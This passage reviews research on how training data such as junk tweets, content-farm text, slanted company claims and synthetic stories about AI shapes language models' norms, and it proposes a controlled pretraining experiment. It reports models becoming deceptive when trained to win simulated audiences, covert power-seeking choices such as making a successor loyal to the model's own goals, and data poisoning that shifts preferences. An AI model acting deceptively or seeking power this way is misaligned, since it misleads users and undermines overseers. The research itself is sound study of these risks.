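All four models reasoned worse after training on junk tweets than after training on control tweets, although Qwen3 4B lost only 1.3 points. AdvBench risk rose in three of the four. Only Llama's psychopathy score rose sharply. Qwen3 4B's score fell from 21.5 to about 2 after training on either kind of tweet.

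Xing and colleagues summarise the four models with Hedges' g, which divides the average difference between two groups by the spread within them. For two groups of four, the standard formula is

g = (1 − 3/23) × (mean for junk − mean for control) / s,

where s is the typical spread of scores among the models in each group. They treat values above 0.3 as more than trivial. Applied to the table, the formula gives about 0.30 for psychopathy and 0.24, as a decline, for reasoning with written steps. Yet reasoning is the more dependable result, because it fell in every model, while Llama supplied 91% of the total rise in psychopathy. The four models differ so much in ability that s is large, and this hides consistent changes within each model.

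The team also trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on engagement junk. Its score on the harder science questions fell from 57.8 to 52.7 when it answered without writing out its steps. The baseline was the original model, not one trained on control tweets, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the junk and how much from further training.

The damage also depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model. At a tenth of the usual rate, the score gap between control and junk training on long texts shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. At ten times the usual rate, even training on control tweets cut Llama's score from 93.9 to 40.3.

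### Whether the tests measured norms

Xing and colleagues group AdvBench and a similar test, HH-RLHF, under the heading "ethical norms." Both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, which is a narrow part of the third sense of learned norms, a tendency to act. An assistant refuses such requests because post-training taught it to. If further training weakens that habit, the assistant will comply more often, even if it hasn't learned that anyone finds the requests acceptable.

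TRAIT turns statements from human personality tests into specific situations with a choice of actions, which is a better design than a questionnaire that asks a model to describe itself. The scores still don't correspond neatly to human personality. After training on engagement junk, Llama scored 75.7 for psychopathy and 89.8 for conscientiousness, although in people psychopathy usually goes with low conscientiousness. Random answering probably doesn't explain this, because it would have lowered the conscientiousness score, which stayed close to 89 or 90 throughout. The tweets may have changed Llama's behaviour by making it more likely to pick callous answers in certain kinds of situations, without necessarily changing its character.

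None of the tests measured what the models had learned about what people want or consider acceptable. Researchers could test this directly by showing the junk-trained and control-trained models pairs of posts, asking which one most readers would be glad to have seen, and comparing the answers with a survey. Milli and colleagues collected that kind of judgement by asking Twitter users which tweets they wanted more of. Researchers could also give both models ordinary writing tasks and count the hashtags, capitals and teasing headlines in the results. The original training used fewer than 4 million tokens per model, counting all three passes, so repeating it for these tests would take little compute.

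The posts also differ from most farmed text. A celebrity's tweet can get 500 reactions without being mass-produced. Farm articles are usually much longer than 30 tokens, and the length rules for web corpora would remove most texts as short as these tweets. The engagement results therefore apply most directly to developers who update existing models with social media posts. The quality definition, which covers clickbait and repetitive promotion, is closer to what farms publish, but its effects were weaker.

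### Attempts to repair the model

The researchers tried several ways to undo the damage to Llama, including having it revise its answers. When Llama criticised its own reasoning, it made even more errors than before. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the criticism, Llama skipped its reasoning less and less often, and after six rounds it did so about as rarely as the original model. This suggests that Llama could still write out its steps when told what was missing. However, GPT-4o-mini also pointed out factual and logical mistakes, so some of the improvement came from a more capable model's help.

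Further training repaired only part of the damage. The 5,000 Alpaca examples that every model received had already narrowed the gap between junk and control models on long texts from 51 points to 19, but on the harder science questions without written steps, the gap grew from 5 points to 7. Even after training on 50,000 examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, the best repaired models remained 17.3 points behind the original model on reasoning with written steps, 9 points behind on long texts and 17.4 points worse on AdvBench. Further next-token training on control tweets worked less well than the Alpaca examples.

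Xing and colleagues conclude that the damage is deeply embedded. It outlasted these repairs, but Alpaca may be a poor remedy for the safety scores. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), researchers taught a model to refuse harmful instructions and then fine-tuned it on between 1,000 and 10,000 harmless Alpaca examples. Its responses to harmful requests got worse as the number of examples grew, most sharply in the middle of that range. The larger Alpaca set may therefore have repaired some effects of the tweets while also weakening refusals. A fairer test would repeat the kind of post-training that a commercial assistant receives, including examples of refusals and comparisons between better and worse answers.

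### When approval is the training target

The Brain Rot study used popularity only to select tweets for the training set. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) instead made approval the goal of training, with models competing for simulated audiences in three settings: selling products, winning votes and attracting engagement on social media.

The difference matters because imitation and competition push a model towards different places. Suppose 10% of a model's product pitches contain an exaggeration. Next-token training on a corpus with the same proportion would keep the rate near 10%. Now suppose the model writes its pitches in pairs, an audience picks the better one of each pair, and developers train the model to imitate the winners. If an exaggerated pitch beats an honest one 60% of the time, a rate of p becomes

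p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6 = 1.2p − 0.2p².

The rate rises to 11.8% after one round and to 43% after ten. The audience's mild preference never changes, but the rate keeps rising because each round starts from the previous round's winners. With these invented numbers, it would eventually approach 100%.

El and Zou found that success and dishonesty rose together in all three settings.

| Setting | Gain in success | Accompanying change |
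|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The models became less truthful even when instructed to stick to the facts. The social media figure is by far the largest, but it is a relative increase, so how serious it is depends on the starting rate. A rise of 188.6% would take disinformation from 1 post in 100 to about 3, or from 10 to about 29.

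These changes resemble farmed content more closely than anything the Brain Rot study measured, because some farms produce deceptive sales pitches and false posts. However, they are changes in what a model does to win, not in its estimate of what people want. The audiences were simulated, so the results also depend on how well they match real buyers, voters and readers. A model could learn to please a simulated audience with claims that real people would distrust.

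The experiment resembles the production of farmed content more than the training of a model on it. Farm operators already select content in the same way, by publishing many items and copying those that draw visitors. An operator who fine-tuned a writing model on the farm's most-clicked articles would be deliberately doing what El and Zou simulated.

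## Whether small parts of a corpus change what a model favours

No experiment found so far pretrains matching models with and without farmed content and then compares their norms. Xing and colleagues instead took finished assistants and trained them further on tweets. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) made the closest pretraining comparison in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, training small models from scratch on raw Common Crawl text and on filtered versions of it. They mainly measured how well the models predicted other documents, and did not test norms.

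Other researchers have tested parts of the argument with different kinds of text. They add or trace a small amount of text on one subject, then check whether the model's choices or predictions on that subject change.

### Documents about how AI systems behave

The clearest evidence that a small addition can change a model's choices comes from an experiment with text about AI. Tice and colleagues pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better-rated text. They left this mix unchanged for one model. For another, they removed most discussion of AI (9.3% of the pretraining data) and replaced it with repeats of the remaining documents. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, such as invented news articles, textbook chapters and stories, making up about 1% of the data. These documents showed AI systems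 behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

Each test question told the model that it was an AI assistant, described a situation and offered one acceptable action and one misaligned action, such as secretly making a successor system loyal to the model's own goals. The score is the share of misaligned choices, so guessing would score 50%. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents per question for each kind of behaviour. They did not cover the other 1,503 questions.

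| Training data | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had a large effect that extended to situations they did not cover. The documents about bad behaviour had a much weaker effect, moving the model from 45% to about chance and making no difference on questions about situations they did not cover. Adding 1% of directly relevant text changed the scores far more than removing 9.3% of the data, so the subject of documents can matter more than their share of the corpus.

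Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, using 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unchanged model still made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the unchanged one. Differences from pretraining therefore persisted after ordinary post-training, but not always in the direction of the added text.

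Each result comes from a single training run, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than doing real work. The post-training was also less extensive than at a leading company, and most of its safety examples dealt with dangerous requests and toxic language rather than deception or power-seeking.

Text about AI may affect a model's behaviour more directly than clickbait does. The added documents linked AI systems to a choice, and the test then had the model act as an AI system in a similar situation. A clickbait article makes no such link, and there is no particular reason to expect an assistant to identify with its publisher. Farmed pages that state outright what people want could change how a model represents people more directly than headlines do, so experiments with repeated claims are a closer comparison for such pages.

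### Repeated claims about companies

Graf and colleagues tested how much slanted text it takes to change which company a model favours. They used three pairs of rivals: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they mixed 40 short questions and answers that favoured one company into ordinary web text, repeating them until they made up between 0.001% and 0.1% of all training tokens. They then checked on 20 new questions whether the model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring that company or to the same answer with the names swapped.

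Models trained without the claims chose the favoured company between 52% and 55% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the claims added.

| Parameters | 0.001% of tokens | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1%, after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
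| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The number of tokens of claims a model trains on explains the results better than the percentage does. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the lowest dose, 0.001%, means about 26,000 tokens of claims for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. This may be why larger models seem more easily swayed at that dose. The smallest model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% both trained on between 260,000 and 290,000 tokens of claims, and they shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points respectively. If this pattern holds for larger models, a farm's claims don't lose their influence just because the rest of the corpus grows.

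By this measure, one small farm would have little effect. If each of the 40 copies of the dog-massage guide contained a 50-token recommendation of a calming bed, the copies would supply 2,000 tokens in total, less than a tenth of the smallest amount in the experiment. A network with thousands of such pages would reach the tested range.

Some of the claims were about people's preferences, such as the claim that pilots prefer flying Boeing planes. The experiment is therefore the closest evidence so far that repeated text can change how a model represents what people want. But Graf and colleagues did not score these claims separately from claims about safety or cost. The models also started with almost no preference between the companies, and might have been harder to shift on a question where most web text agreed.

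Instruction tuning, which trained the models on example chat and safety answers, removed much of the effect. At the highest dose, about 40% of the shift remained in the smallest model, compared with 4% and 14% in the two largest. At the lower doses, about a fifth remained in the largest model. The remaining shifts in the larger models are too small to measure well, since a shift of 2.6 points amounts to fewer than two of the 60 test questions.

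The researchers also tried the claims as plain text without question and answer labels, the version most like an ordinary article. This shifted the preferences of the two largest base models by 17 and 18 points, but almost none of the shift remained after instruction tuning. The tuning data contained none of the slanted claims, and the researchers added no examples to correct them. It's unclear whether the preference disappeared or only stopped showing in the chat format used for the test.

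### Volunteer edits to Wikipedia

Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, studied 125 edits that a volunteer group had made to 115 Wikipedia articles to change coverage of animal welfare. The volunteers added sourced information on the subject to pages about restaurants, supermarkets and politicians. The researchers, who disclose that they work for animal welfare research organisations, concluded that the edits measurably shape how models handle animal welfare.

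Most of their evidence consists of attribution scores, which estimate how strongly a training document influences a particular prediction. One method compares how a document and a question would each change the model's parameters if used for training. For 80 questions about animal welfare, the volunteers' passages made up 68% of the five highest-scoring passages per question, compared with 52% for 90 other questions about the same companies and people. Chance would give 50%, because half the passages in the comparison came from the volunteers.

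The scores show that the method can match text to its subject, but not that the edits changed the model's view of animal welfare. The other half of the passages came from the same articles but covered topics such as company history or store locations. A passage about caged hens should score higher than a list of stores on a question about hens, whoever wrote it.

The researchers also fine-tuned one copy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 118 of the volunteers' passages and another on 118 random Wikipedia passages. They then measured each model's perplexity on animal welfare text. Perplexity is e raised to the average log loss, so a perplexity of 8.4 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8.4 equally likely tokens. The model trained on the volunteers' passages scored 8.4, the one trained on Wikipedia scored 12.4, and the original scored 11.9.

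Training on the edits made the model better at predicting similar text. The abstract says the test passages were held out from training, but the methods section appears to describe testing on the training passages, so memorisation could explain some of the gain. The researchers did not compare the edits with animal welfare text by other writers, or test what a chatbot would say about a restaurant or whether it would give more weight to animals. They argue that the edits have already influenced leading commercial models, because these also train on Wikipedia, but they did not measure this. Their argument applies less well to content farms, because developers often repeat Wikipedia in training and may give farmed pages little weight.

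### Political and moral leanings

Researchers can also compare the opinions in a whole corpus with those of the model trained on it. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) did this for three families of open models in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They sampled documents from each corpus and had language models label their positions on eight issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. With S documents in favour of a policy and O against it, the corpus's stance is

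(S − O) / (S + O).

For example, 300 documents in favour and 100 against give a stance of 0.5. The researchers measured the models' own stances with 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. Across the issues, the models' stances had an average correlation of 0.88 with those of their training data.

Politically engaged documents made up only about 5% of the pretraining samples, so a model can pick up a consistent leaning from a small part of its corpus. But the correlation between models and corpora is weaker evidence that the data caused the leaning than it seems, because the corpora also correlated with each other, at 0.96 on average. If two corpora correlate at 0.96 and a model correlates at 0.88 with one of them, the model must correlate at 0.71 or more with the other, even if it never trained on that corpus. Each correlation also rests on only eight issues.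 Ceron and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that changing the data would change the models.

Post-training data complicates the comparison. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 6 to 1 in the example answers used to post-train Olmo 3, and by about 1.8 to 1 in its main pretraining corpus. The base model already leaned the same way as the finished assistant on most issues, so post-training probably strengthened an existing leaning instead of creating one.

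In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked eight assistants about 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. At least 1,500 people had answered the same question about each case in a survey. The researchers also collected documents on each case from five corpora and had a language model score the documents' support for the court's decision. The assistants' answers matched the leanings of the corpora but did not correlate strongly with the survey answers.

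This fits the idea that models learn what people publish more readily than what people think. However, only two of the eight assistants had definitely trained on the exact corpus the researchers compared them with. A corpus's leaning on a question can also depend on very few pages, since a search for one case about lethal injection found just 206 documents.

State media is a closer parallel to farmed content, because an organisation can publish a lot of text with the same slant. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) report six studies of how such text affects models through their training data. They found that models favour governments more in the languages of countries with less media freedom, a result the researchers describe as correlational. In two further tests of commercial models, questions in Chinese produced more positive answers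 about China's leaders and institutions than the same questions in English.

A publisher can supply a much larger share of the text in one language than of the whole corpus. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media supplies up to 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. Farmed text can also be concentrated in one language, as the Slovak Firebase farm showed. But farmed text may promote a particular view less consistently than state media does, because most farms only want visits, while state media tries to persuade its readers.

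For moral norms, the evidence concerns what models represent more than what they favour. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the numbers computed inside seven base models as they processed moral language. All seven separated five kinds of moral concern, such as care and fairness, before any post-training. Post-training strengthened or weakened these distinctions but did not create them. A model can distinguish fairness from loyalty without preferring either, so these results don't show which moral concerns the models favour.

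### Showing the model where a page came from

If a model picks up habits from content farms because it can't tell them from ordinary publishers, developers could label the sources. Gao and colleagues put each page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so the model would also work without labels. A base model learns a weighted average over sources, and the label helps identify which source a text comes from.

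A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average benchmark score of a standard model trained on 240 billion. The labels also let users influence its answers. On a test of common sense, it scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia website and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. It wrote less toxic text when the prompt began with Wikipedia's address.

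These are good results for skills and toxicity, but Gao and colleagues did not test norms. On Social IQa, a benchmark about social situations, the labelled model scored 52.6% and the standard one 54.2%. That difference could easily be chance, because the test used 1,000 questions and each model was trained only once.

Labelling pages with their web addresses may work poorly for networks of farms. Gao and colleagues found that scrambled addresses also helped, which suggests that the labels work mainly by grouping pages by source. A farm on one large domain would form one group, but a farm that spreads its articles over dozens of domains would look like dozens of publishers. Developers who had identified a network could give all its domains the same label. They could also label pages by topic or quality score, two alternatives that *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compares with web addresses.

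Two studies with artificial data help explain when labels work. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), models stored fewer facts from the useful training text when seven-eighths of the data was junk. Putting a special token in front of the useful documents reduced this loss, even without any explanation of what the token meant. But in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), models trained with labels were worse at working out the type of text from a short, unlabelled prompt, and only caught up when the prompt was longer. People often ask assistants short questions, so labels could make it harder for a model to recognise that someone wants an ordinary article.

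### Adding text with the wanted norms

Developers can also add documents that show the behaviour they want. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, this worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and it worked late in training. When they added 500 million tokens of good examples in the last 1% of base training, the finished assistant made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time. Adding ten times as many tokens throughout training reduced the figure only slightly more, to 13.2%. The added documents lowered average scores on seven ability tests by two to four percentage points.

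*Teach reality, not ethics* (2026) describes a similar test of whether such gains come from the content or simply from further training. The researchers continued pretraining a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents about the shared welfare of people, nature and AI, then counted how often it found an option that was good for all three. The original model did so in 22 of 40 situations, the trained model in 33, and a model trained on the same amount of similar writing without the welfare theme in 17. With one training run and 40 questions, the drop from 22 to 17 could be chance, but the gap between 33 and 17 is good evidence that the content mattered.

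Later training can weaken what a model learns from such documents. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), researchers added text about compassion for animals late in base training and then fine-tuned the model. Fine-tuning it to be generally helpful reduced its compassion more than fine-tuning it to write code did. A developer who adds text about what people want from a dog guide should therefore test the finished assistant as well as the base model.

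For farmed content, the equivalent would be accounts of how readers judge what they read, such as interviews with dog owners about which advice helped them. Such text could teach a model that people click on teasing headlines and resent them afterwards. But somebody has to decide which preferences the text should describe, and an invented survey could mislead a model as easily as farmed content does.

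### The case for keeping some bad text

Removing every farmed page might also remove the examples that teach a model to recognise farmed writing. The best evidence for this concern comes from research on toxic text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on about 20 billion tokens from C4, a filtered web corpus. They added 4chan posts as 0% to 25% of the total and trained each version twice.

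As expected, 4chan posts in the training data made the base model more toxic, but they also made several methods of reducing toxicity more effective. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on prompts about groups such as ethnic minorities and disabled people. "Steering" means shifting the model's internal numbers away from a pattern associated with toxicity while it generates text.

| Method of reducing toxicity | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
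|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Li and colleagues attribute the benefit of adding toxic posts to how models store concepts. A model that has seen little toxic text may represent toxicity with the same internal numbers it uses for unrelated ideas, so removing toxicity disturbs those ideas too. With more examples, the model represents toxicity more distinctly, and later training can target it. Measurements of the models' internal numbers supported this explanation. For steering, the benefit was greatest at about 10% toxic posts, but fine-tuning on example answers gained very little from the added posts.

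Other studies give reasons not to filter everything. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that removing toxic text made models less likely to write it but also worse at recognising it. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compared models whose safety interventions began at different points in pretraining. Under standard sampling, the safest base models were those whose interventions began after 20% or 60% of training. The model trained only on safe data, without the interventions, was the least safe.

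Farmed text may not produce the same benefit. A 4chan post full of insults is easy to tell apart from C4, but a fluent farm article looks like many ordinary guides. Without labels, more examples of farmed text might strengthen its habits in the model without teaching the model to recognise them. The finding also doesn't justify keeping a particular amount of farmed text, since 10% was best for one kind of text, one model size and one method.

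The experiments by Mohri and colleagues raise the same issue for junk in general. Models trained on raw Common Crawl text made better predictions than models trained on five filtered versions, but only if they had at least 330 million parameters and trained for long enough. Even adding documents with their words in random order helped the larger models. For their whole 240-trillion-token archive, Mohri and colleagues estimate that raw text would overtake one standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ calculations. That is about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite, so filters are likely to remain useful for some time.

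They make an important exception for false statements in text that otherwise looks good. A model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will learn the wrong capital. They searched Common Crawl for documents relevant to test questions and found many more that supported the correct answers than contradicted them. On astronomy, for example, an average of 2.03 documents per question supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. Nobody has made a similar count for claims about what people want. A fluent farm article claiming that every worried dog owner needs a calming bed belongs with these harmful false statements rather than with harmless junk.

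### How far post-training can correct a model

Post-training, which every commercial assistant already receives, removed most of the company preferences in the larger models that Graf and colleagues tested, but it left a 25-point gap between two of the models that Tice and colleagues trained. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify the reason. The company preferences may have been narrow associations with a few names, while the documents about AI may have changed how the model represented the character it was playing.

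Post-training can also pass on leanings from pretraining. Many developers use a reward model, a language model trained to score answers, to decide which behaviour to reinforce. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built from different base models retain some of those models' differences in values, even after training on people's preferences. More preference data narrowed these differences. If farmed text made a base model overestimate how much people like padded, sales-heavy writing, a reward model built from it could reward that writing in the assistant.

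Developers can correct such a habit only if they look for it. Toxicity and deception have standard tests, and post-training data includes many examples meant to reduce them. A guide that ends by needlessly recommending a purchase is polite and harmless by those standards, so the people or models comparing answers may not rate it lower.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would pretrain otherwise identical models on four versions of a corpus, to separate the effect of farming from that of AI authorship. Each version would add the same number of tokens to the same base text, drawn from either farmed human-written text, farmed AI-written text, non-farmed human-written text, or non-farmed AI-written text.

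| | Written by people | Written by language models |
|---|---|---|
| **Farmed** | Articles from content farms before 2022 | Articles from AI content farms |
| **Not farmed** | Ordinary guides, blogs and reviews | AI-written pages from businesses and other sites with a real service |

The four groups should match in subject, length and format, so that differences between the models don't arise because one group contains more text about pets. All the pages should already have passed a standard filter, because pages that developers discard cannot affect their models. Researchers should identify farms by evidence about the publisher, such as shared advertising accounts or repeated templates, because choosing pages that look like clickbait would miss the polite articles that are hardest for a model to recognise.

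Five runs of each of the four versions would take about 3,840 processor-hours, less than a fifth of what Tice and colleagues used for a single model. This estimate is based on the runs by Li and colleagues, each of which took at most 12 hours on 16 processors, or 192 processor-hours. The repeated runs are necessary because training on the same text in a different order can also change a model's answers.

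The main test would compare the models' predictions of people's preferences with survey answers. Researchers could show a representative group of people pairs of headlines, articles or video descriptions, one of each pair designed to catch attention. They would record which item people clicked on and, after they had read or watched both, which they were glad to have seen. For each pair i, let pᵢ be the share of people who were glad to have seen the attention-catching item, and mᵢ the model's prediction of that share. Over n pairs, the average error is

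E = (1/n) Σ |mᵢ − pᵢ|.

Suppose the control model predicts that 35% of people were glad to have seen a teasing headline's article, and the model trained on farmed text predicts 45%. If the survey shows that 30% were glad, farmed text has raised the error from 5 points to 15. If it shows that 50% were glad, farmed text has reduced the error from 15 points to 5. The survey is therefore needed to tell whether a change in the model's predictions is a distortion. The clicks would help to explain any change. If farmed text made a model treat attention as approval, its predictions would move towards what people clicked on and away from what they were glad to have seen.

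Existing tests could check for wider effects. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) cites several, including WorldValuesBench, which covers values in many cultures, and SimBench, which tests how well models simulate human behaviour. The researchers would still need their own questions, some about the subjects that farms cover most and some about subjects they rarely touch. An effect that appeared equally on both would more likely come from a general change in the model than from the farms' claims. Separate tests should cover what people consider acceptable, such as whether it is all right to use frightening scenes to keep toddlers watching, and how the models write when someone asks for a plain guide to calming a nervous dog.

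Small base models are poor at answering survey questions directly, so researchers should compare the probabilities the models give to different answers, as Graf and colleagues did. They should then give all the models the same post-training and repeat the tests. Larger models may recognise farms better, so the next step would be to add the four groups of text near the end of a larger model's training, where Tice and colleagues found strong effects. If the base models differ but the finished assistants do not, developers could rely on post-training to correct the problem. If the assistants also differ, developers would have a reason to identify farms before training, even when a farm's pages improve benchmark scores.
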